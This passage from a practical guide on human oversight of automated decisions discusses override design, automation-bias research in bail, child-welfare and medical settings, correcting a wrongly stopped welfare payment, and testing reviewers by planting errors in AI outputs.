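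Organisations should expect many of these challenges to succeed. The ICO's AI guidance gives two reasons why a machine-learning system that is accurate overall can fail in the cases people contest. The person may be an outlier whose circumstances differ substantially from those in the training data, or the developers may have made a questionable assumption, such as grouping everyone aged 20 to 39 together. The system then treats a 39-year-old like a 20-year-old and possibly very differently from a 40-year-old. The reviewer needs enough access to the system's design to find such problems.

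The reviewer can read the evidence and write down who they think lives at the flat before opening the system's reasons, so that they don't simply look for support for the decision.

### How the screen can favour acceptance

An official with full authority to reject a recommendation may still find it easier to accept. The Home Office's IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) tool recommends which immigration case an official should consider next and for what action, and the official accepts or rejects the recommendation.

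Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year obtaining documents about IPIC through freedom of information requests. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* says that officials must explain why they reject an IPIC recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have less time to reverse a mistaken acceptance than a mistaken rejection.

The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) reports the Home Office's account that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. An accepted recommendation has no effect until an official enters the action in the main casework system. The ICO read the withheld material and accepted this description, but it was ruling on whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret and did not rule on whether officials review cases properly.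 The claim about unequal explanations rests on Privacy International's reading of the disclosed documents.

Both accounts can be true. Accepting takes some effort if the official has to enter the action in a separate casework system. But copying it there doesn't make anyone reconsider whether the action is justified, while writing a reason might.

In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second Home Office algorithm. Lawyers for affected migrants, quoted in Privacy International's announcement, report that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. One would expect this when the software never prompts officials for reasons, though an official who records no reason may still have had one. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group, listed IPIC in October 2026 among the AI tools the immigration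 system was trialling or using.

If rejecting a recommendation takes three minutes longer than accepting it, an official who ought to reject 20 of the day's 60 recommendations spends an extra hour doing the job properly. The simplest remedy is to ask officials, whether they accept or reject, for the fact that settled the matter and the page where they found it. A blank comment box won't work, because people will paste "agree" into it. Officials should also have as long to change an acceptance as to change a rejection.

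The agency also has to decide what happens when an official does not respond. A recommendation to stop Rosa's payment should expire if nobody answers it, not take effect after 48 hours. But if the system recommends paying an overdue benefit, letting the recommendation expire leaves the claimant without money. The agency should default to whichever outcome would do less harm if it turned out to be wrong.

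An official who can't settle a case should be able to pass it to a specialist without hurting their own performance figures. The AI's recommendation should have no effect until the specialist decides, and the specialist needs a deadline so that the claimant isn't left waiting indefinitely.

### Good and bad grounds for overturning

The strongest ground for overturning a decision is a fact the system didn't have, such as Rosa's phone call in July. A wrong input is nearly as strong a ground if it could have changed the result. A misspelt street name is worth correcting, but it isn't a reason to reject a fraud score that doesn't use it.

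An official can also overturn a recommendation because the case is unlike those the system was tested on. For example, software built around weekly wages would classify someone who fishes for a living and is paid twice a year as rich in the months they are paid and destitute in the others. Since every claimant is unusual in some way, the official should be able to name the difference and explain how it would cause the system to err.

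A hunch alone is a weaker reason to overturn a decision. An experienced officer's unease may come from a real clue they haven't yet put into words, so it is a good reason to spend ten more minutes on the file. If they still find nothing, they should ask a colleague to look at it before overturning the decision.

Research on child welfare shows what people can do when they have better information than the system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They see a risk score, historical records and what the caller told them. De-Arteaga and colleagues' *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) covers a period when the tool showed a score for 92.5% of reports. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case if the score for the child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more.

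During this period a fault miscalculated some of the inputs, so workers saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared these with the scores the tool should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, connects this to the workers' access to the correct family history in the county's data systems. Because the fault was an accident, the workers were doing their real jobs, not taking part in an experiment. But a decision that agrees with the correct score may still be wrong, and nobody learns for certain what was happening in the homes the county did not investigate.

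Allegheny's rule also shows that it can be defensible to require more work for one decision than for the alternative. Dropping a high-risk case took more work than investigating it, which makes sense if missing a child in danger is worse than an unnecessary visit. IPIC's design reportedly also requires more work to leave someone alone, but a mistaken immigration enforcement action can itself do serious harm.

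### How much discretion to leave people

Evidence from bail decisions is much less favourable to human judgement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Their data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to the NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. A court can observe whether a released defendant misses a hearing or commits another offence, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues therefore developed statistical methods to estimate how accurate the judges' decisions were despite the missing outcomes.

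One study found that 90% of the judges it examined did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most were no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to override. If a tool makes the right yes-or-no recommendation 80% of the time, reversing ten of its recommendations at random will on average correct two mistakes and create eight.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The 2023 paper offers suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events. This fits the grounds above, since a fact the algorithm lacked is a better reason to override it than a vivid one. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the work in 2025.

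The two studies measure different things. Allegheny's workers, who could see the right records, did relatively well at resisting scores that a fault had corrupted. The bail study tested whether overrides improved on an algorithm overall. A welfare officer could be very good at noticing that a file has the wrong man in it but poor at predicting who will commit fraud.

Another study of bail suggests that recommendations influence judges partly by protecting them from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges can point to the recommendation if a released defendant reoffends, but lose that defence if they override it. If the same applies to claims handlers,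 some will accept recommendations they doubt to avoid blame.

The case for limiting officials' discretion is therefore serious. If most overrides make decisions worse, the freedom to override harms the people affected, and two claimants with identical facts can get different answers. An agency could allow overrides only on listed grounds, or only by officials with a proven record.

Both limits have problems. A list of grounds can't anticipate every fault, and the Allegheny workers were useful because nobody had expected the inputs to be wrong. An agency can identify the officials who override well only if it can observe outcomes, and often it can't. Strict limits may also have legal consequences. If a supervisor must approve every override, the supervisor holds the authority to change the decision. For the human involvement to be meaningful, the supervisor then has to consider the evidence.

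On balance, an agency should let officials overturn any recommendation but require evidence whether they overturn it or accept it. An override that corrects a fact can take effect at once. One that rests only on a different judgement of the same facts should go to a second reader, and the claimant shouldn't lose money while waiting. The agency can tighten or relax the rule once it has results for both kinds of override.

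### One stopped payment, from complaint to correction

Suppose nobody had checked Rosa's file and the system had stopped her $200 weekly payment on Tuesday 10 November. The agency writes to tell her that the system flagged her as living with a partner, cites the neighbour's call and the alleged stay in August, and gives her a number to ring.

Rosa rings on 13 November and tells the officer that the man was her brother and that she had informed the agency in July. The officer logs the call as a challenge and a request for human review, and arranges for payments to resume on 24 November, after she has missed two, while the review continues.

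A senior officer reads the July phone notes and the school's record of Mark Lind collecting Leo, neither of which the system used. Rosa sends a hospital letter showing that she was a patient in August. The neighbour reported that a man had moved in but never gave his name, and nothing else in the file suggests a partner. On 27 November, two weeks after the call, the senior officer reverses the decision. The error has spread further than the payment, however:

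| What the error reached | Correction | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Payments due on 10 and 17 November | Pay $400, plus the $30 late fee her landlord charged | The money is in her account |
| A $2,800 debt for the 14 payments from 4 August to 3 November | Cancel it and recall it from any collector | The balance is zero and the collector confirms closure |
| Her customer record | Correct the entries about Martin Hale and a partner; add the July call | A new summary names her brother and mentions no partner |
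| An after-school care scheme that copied the record and raised her fees | Notify the scheme and ask it to decide again and refund $90 | The scheme confirms both in writing |
| Training data that lists her as a proven case of fraud | Change the label | The next version of the model uses the corrected label |

The agency finds the later decisions by listing everyone who received the record after the error entered it. It can't order the care scheme to change its decision, but it can withdraw the information that decision relied on. For the training data, the ICO suggests feeding corrected decisions back into the system so that it is less likely to repeat the mistake.

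Somebody should recheck Rosa's file after the next two payments. Systems often copy records from one another overnight, and a copy that still contains the old entry could overwrite the correction. She should also get a letter listing what the agency corrected and whom it told, so that she can prove the correction was made if the error comes back.

Other claimants may have lost payments in the same way without complaining, so the agency should search for and review cases where the system identified a partner from a relative's name or an unconfirmed report. If it finds serious or frequent mistakes, the ICO expects it to act immediately and, if necessary, suspend the system.

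Money would not be enough if Rosa had already lost her flat. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, calls for "counterfactual reparation", which means acknowledging and repairing the alternatives that a person lost when an AI-led decision failed. The paper is philosophical and mainly about life-shaping choices, such as a career, so it gives an agency no formula. But the agency can ask where Rosa would be if it had never stopped the payment. She would have a home she could afford and Leo would be at the same school, so help finding a flat nearby would repair more of the damage than $400 in back pay.

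## Test whether the reviewers catch errors

An officer found the mistake about Rosa Lind's brother, but the welfare agency can't tell from one success how many other mistakes its officers miss. To find out, it has to test them on cases where it already knows the right answer. Asking officers whether they check is much easier, and surveys that ask this get reassuring answers.

### What people say about checking

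In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, 84% of businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking of its outputs, 67% reported a significant amount, and 2% reported none. The survey reached 3,500 businesses by telephone between February and May 2025. According to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research Report*, interviewers asked for the person responsible for technology, which misses "shadow AI", the tools staff use without approval. That person will know the company's policy on checking but may never have watched a claims handler check outputs.

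Members of the public give similar answers. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check generative AI output at least some of the time, for example against other online sources. That could mean checking every output or one in twenty. Neither survey's figures show how many errors the checking found.

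### Applicants rejected at a glance

The UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, gathered evidence for *Recruitment rewired* from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk to it between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that their hiring managers made the decisions and the software only helped. The report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

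In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates each applicant red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. It also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% automated rejections entirely.

These managers checked some applications, so their employers could have truthfully reported "significant" checking in the government's survey. But the managers checked the applicants for whom the tool's errors would have been found anyway. If the tool overrates a weak candidate, the interview will probably reveal the mistake, but a strong candidate it rated red won't get an interview.

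The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them. It looked at how they organised their hiring, not at the outcomes, so its findings don't show how many good applicants were rejected. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that 16 organisations have committed to improving their practices after the ICO wrote to them.

### How many planted errors experts caught

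Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this with an AI tool that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves, rating each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own.

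The researchers had changed some of the AI scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. Afterwards they discarded 8 of the 34 planted errors because the experts' own views were unclear or spotting the error required knowledge outside the video.

The experts caught 44% of the remaining 26 errors, meaning that they rated their agreement with the false score at 1 or 2 out of 5. They also doubted 10% of the correct scores. Bigger errors were easier to catch:

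| Size of the planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

A four-point error turns the lowest possible score into the highest or the reverse, and the experts still let 45% of those pass.

Suppose reviewers with these rates checked 1,000 outputs, of which 50 were wrong. They would doubt 22 of the wrong outputs and 95 of the correct ones, so fewer than one doubt in five would be justified. A doubt should prompt a closer look at the file before anyone reverses the output.

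The experts seldom changed their own score when they doubted the AI's. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. This was often harmless, because an expert who disagreed with the AI tool could leave their own score alone. A claims handler, however, usually starts with the AI output on the screen, and it goes into the file unless they act. An organisation testing its handlers should therefore count an error as caught only if the handler keeps it out of the file.

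Teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another, so a handler comparing dates of birth may do much better. The reference scores also came from one researcher, who took the AI tool's comments into account. But the experts missed factual errors too. All 12 at first accepted a biology video that put DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division, an error the AI tool flagged. Adding another expert with the same background probably wouldn't have helped.

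### Doctors given wrong advice

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when an AI system gives bad advice to a professional. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that received unaltered advice.

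The average probably understates the harm done by a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases contained no planted error and some physicians never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Because everyone took it, the trial can't show whether the course helped, only that those who took it could still be misled.

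The trial compared bad advice with good advice, but an organisation may also want to know whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals, which suggests that it is. Wrong AI support made them less accurate than they were unaided.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, an AI tool that searches medical literature, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

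In 48 cases the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the more plausible errors may have come with more convincing sources. Even so, a citation that seems to fit does little to protect against errors if the reviewer misreads what it supports.

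The study's counts also make it possible to work out how the physicians would have done as CORA's reviewers:

| | CORA right (644) | CORA wrong (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

Physicians using CORA answered correctly on about a third of the questions it got wrong and incorrectly on about 10% of those it got right. CORA alone made 92 errors, while the physicians using it made 128. The questions were exam-style, and nobody had appointed the physicians to verify CORA. But a hospital that looked only at the rise in the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% would miss that CORA was more accurate on its own.

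### Whether a person and an AI system do better together

This problem is older than language models. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), participants read descriptions of defendants and estimated how likely each was to reoffend. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score made worse predictions than the algorithm, according to *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French privacy regulator's research lab. These participants couldn't accurately judge their own performance or the algorithm's, and they amplified its bias against certain kinds of defendant.

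The 2024 review of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, mentioned earlier, found a similar shortfall on average. More recent medical studies had similar results. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted in Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two working alone. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 70 clinicians collaborated with AI on a diagnosis. The clinicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that they did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

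An organisation doesn't always need the reviewer and the system together to be the best performer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for effective oversight: the person can take over when the system fails, the person can detect its errors, and the two together do better than either could alone. The welfare agency needs officers who can detect errors, even if they would be poor at predicting fraud by themselves, because a claimant could lose her rent money.

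### Why reviewers miss errors

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the mistakes caused by automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. An officer makes an error of commission by recording that Rosa lives with her former husband, and an error of omission by missing her July phone call because the summary left it out. A test that plants only false statements will not measure errors of omission.

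The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes automation bias to mental shortcuts, overlooked warning signs and the belief that the system's judgement is superior. The last explanation may not always apply. In a 2021 experiment that Barot describes, doctors received advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a person, although people had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the supposed AI advice lower, yet bad advice made their diagnoses worse whichever label it carried. Barot suggests that the doctors may have seen the advice before forming their own view. If so, telling reviewers to distrust AI would not solve the problem.

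Rare errors make matters worse. If 3% of summaries are wrong, a handler who reads 60 a day will meet about two errors, and one who catches 44% of them will notice fewer than one. Every correct summary is another reason to expect the next one to be correct. Dratsch and colleagues built up this kind of confidence deliberately by showing 27 radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions, supposedly from a new AI product. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

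| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 cases, so the study can't show how radiologists would behave if one in a thousand were wrong.

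Repetitive work makes it hard to stay attentive. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked the repetition even though they had to comment on only five conversations a week, and they couldn't see whether their comments changed anything. A claims handler may read more summaries in a morning than these tutors reviewed in a month, though a study of eight people can't measure how many errors boredom causes.

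*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined how time pressure affects medical experts' use of AI advice. The experts judged whether more than a quarter of the cells in tissue images were tumour cells. After seeing the advice, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure left that share almost unchanged but seemed to make the mistakes larger. The numbers were too small for the researchers to rely on more than descriptive statistics. Barot cites other work in which people with very little time to decide followed the algorithm closely.

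There is less evidence on fluent writing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident, well-written AI text increases automation bias, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. *Trusting the Tool* mentions research in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Over years of reviewing, this could add to the loss of skill that Medical Economics lists as one reason physicians add little to an accurate system. Another reason it lists is algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, which leads experts in particular to override advice even after learning that it is more accurate than their own judgment.

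### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy for automation bias in a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training. They assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, the average rating from three other language models, shown as a percentage and a red, amber or green light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

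Running three extra models on each output costs money. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. Using planted errors may also make the method look more effective than it is, because the researchers inserted them by hand and the other models had no particular reason to share them. If all four models misread the same handwriting in the same way, the physician would see a green light on a wrong output.

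Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but it doesn't remove it. In the cases where CORA was wrong, the physicians who used it had already written down 48 correct answers, and they still gave up 17 of them. A handler who assesses every claim independently also saves little time by using the tool. An insurer could require independent assessment for refusals and for a random sample of other claims.

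Explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify than to work out from scratch, and otherwise they can increase over-reliance. Their format matters too. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 radiologists each reviewed 20 cases. They improved most when the model set out its reasoning step by step, and were at greater risk of following wrong advice when it listed possible diagnoses.

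Better tools can make the work more bearable. Faas and colleagues added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to focus on, and a way to share cases with other tutors. The tutors found the work more stimulating and less isolated. They were still unsure whether their corrections mattered, and no screen design can fix that if nobody acts on the corrections. An agency can address this doubt with little effort by telling officers each month which faults they reported and what changed as a result.

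Familiarity with AI tools does not alone make reviewers better at catching errors. In a psychiatric study that Barot reviews, clinicians who were more familiar with such systems followed fewer recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Training should make reviewers better at distinguishing right recommendations from wrong ones, and an organisation can learn whether the training has worked only by testing them.

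### Why the reversal rate misleads

Many organisations already know what share of AI outputs their reviewers reverse, but this figure can make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. The reviewers catch 25 of those and wrongly overturn 2% of the 950 correct ones, which is 19. They have reversed 44 outputs, close to the true number of errors, even though they missed 25 errors and added 19 new ones. After review, 44 outputs are wrong, down from 50.

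Other teams could report the same reversal rate:

| | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Total reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team in the example | 25 | 19 | 44 | 44 |
| Team that overturns only errors | 44 | 0 | 44 | 6 |
| Team that reverses at random | 2 | 42 | 44 | 90 |

At six minutes per output, each team has spent 100 hours reviewing. The first team has removed a net six errors, which took almost 17 hours of review for each, and the third has made the outputs much worse. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If the 25 corrected outputs would have stopped people's benefits and the 19 new errors are misspelt street names, the first team's work was worthwhile.

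A very low reversal rate can be more informative, as long as the organisation knows the system's error rate. Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into groups that received different kinds of help, and clerks could refuse the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics showing that they did so in just under 1 case in 100. If 5% of the results were wrong, the clerks can't have corrected more than a fifth of the errors. If only 0.5% were wrong, they could have corrected them all.

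The clerks accepted the profiles mostly because they lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors. Some may have recognised wrong profiles and accepted them anyway. A reversal rate doesn't show whether reviewers missed an error or noticed it and let it through, and these problems need different remedies.

Tracking the reversal rate is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and a sudden change needs an explanation. If reversals fall from 4% to 1% in a month, the model may have improved, or a new productivity target may have discouraged staff from overturning its outputs.

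### Plant errors without harming anyone

The insurer can test its handlers by planting errors in the claim summaries they review. It should base these on the errors it found when it measured the tool, such as swapped digits, a spouse's date of birth and letters that the summary ignored. If it plants only glaring mistakes, the handlers will appear better at catching errors than they are. Somebody should also confirm that the file contains the evidence to expose each planted error, as Dong and colleagues did when they discarded 8 of their 34.

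A false statement planted in a real claimant's file could cause the harm the review is meant to prevent, so the insurer should use invented claimants, or closed files with the names and other identifying details changed. The software has to block these cases from triggering a payment, a letter or a change to the customer record, even if a handler approves them. The insurer should test this block before it plants any cases in the live queue. One person outside the team keeps the list of planted cases and removes them after review.

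Handlers should know that tests take place and what the insurer does with the results, but not which cases are tests. Knowing about the tests may make them somewhat more careful than usual. Keeping the tests secret would avoid that, but the insurer would risk losing the trust of staff it also expects to report their own mistakes.

Planted errors have to be rare, or the handlers will start to expect them. If one in every 100 summaries contains a planted error, the team will see 100 of them in about 17 working days and spend about ten hours in total reviewing those summaries. If the handlers catch 44, the 95% confidence interval for the team's catch rate is about 35% to 54%. Each handler will have seen only about ten planted errors, and someone who catches four of ten could have a true rate anywhere from 17% to 69%. The insurer can therefore use the results to judge its review process but shouldn't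 use them to rank its staff.

Employers should test rejections in particular. An employer whose tool rates applicants red, amber or green could add an invented applicant who is well qualified but rated red. If the manager rejects that applicant without opening the application, the employer has evidence that the manager relies on the rating without checking it, which a survey of managers would probably miss.

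### Count false alarms, time the reviews and check them blind

The insurer also needs to know how often handlers spoil correct summaries. It can mix in test cases without errors and have somebody recheck a sample of the summaries that handlers changed or rejected.

Recording how long each review takes helps to explain the results. Comparing the first and last hours of a shift can reveal fatigue. But a long review doesn't prove that the handler checked carefully, since they may have left the file open during lunch. A compulsory minimum time would only teach handlers to wait before clicking.

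Planted errors only test whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. To find other kinds, the insurer should have a second person check a random sample of finished cases, both approved and changed. This person should read the original letters and write down the important facts before seeing the AI summary or the first handler's decision.

Suppose the first handler found 18 errors in the sample and the second found 20, of which 12 were the same. The first handler caught 12 of the second's 20, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. Statisticians can also estimate the total number of errors from the overlap:

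total errors ≈ (found by first × found by second) ÷ found by both = (18 × 20) ÷ 12 = 30

The two handlers found 26 different errors between them, so about four probably escaped both. The formula assumes that the handlers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. When some errors are hard for everyone to find, as the DNA replication mistake was for the 12 experts, the true total will be higher than this estimate.

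### Act on the results

The insurer should decide before the test what result would be unacceptable. If the head of claims sets the limit after seeing the result, it will tend to match whatever the team achieved. With a 3% error rate, 10,000 summaries contain 300 errors, and handlers who catch 44% of them miss 168. Whether that is tolerable depends on how the errors affect claimants.

The right response to a poor result depends on why the handlers missed the errors:

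| What the test shows | Likely cause | First thing to change |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers never opened the page that exposed the error | Too little time, or sources that are hard to reach | Fewer cases per handler, or a link to the page |
| They opened the page but missed the error | Lack of knowledge, or fatigue | Training on that kind of error, or shorter sessions |
| They noticed the error but approved the summary | Targets, or fear of a supervisor | The targets, and who can question a rejection |
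| They rejected many correct summaries | Distrust of the tool, or unclear standards | Require evidence for each correction |

After making a change, the insurer should test again with new planted errors. It should also retest whenever the model changes, because a better model may make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to spot. If the handlers still miss too many, the insurer should stop counting their review as a safeguard and either restrict the tool to uses where those errors do little harm or withdraw it.

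If the handlers missed most of the planted dates that belonged to a spouse, they have probably missed real errors of the same kind in cases they have already approved. The insurer should search its old files for claimants whose recorded date of birth matches that of someone else on the policy, and correct any errors before they lead to a refused claim.
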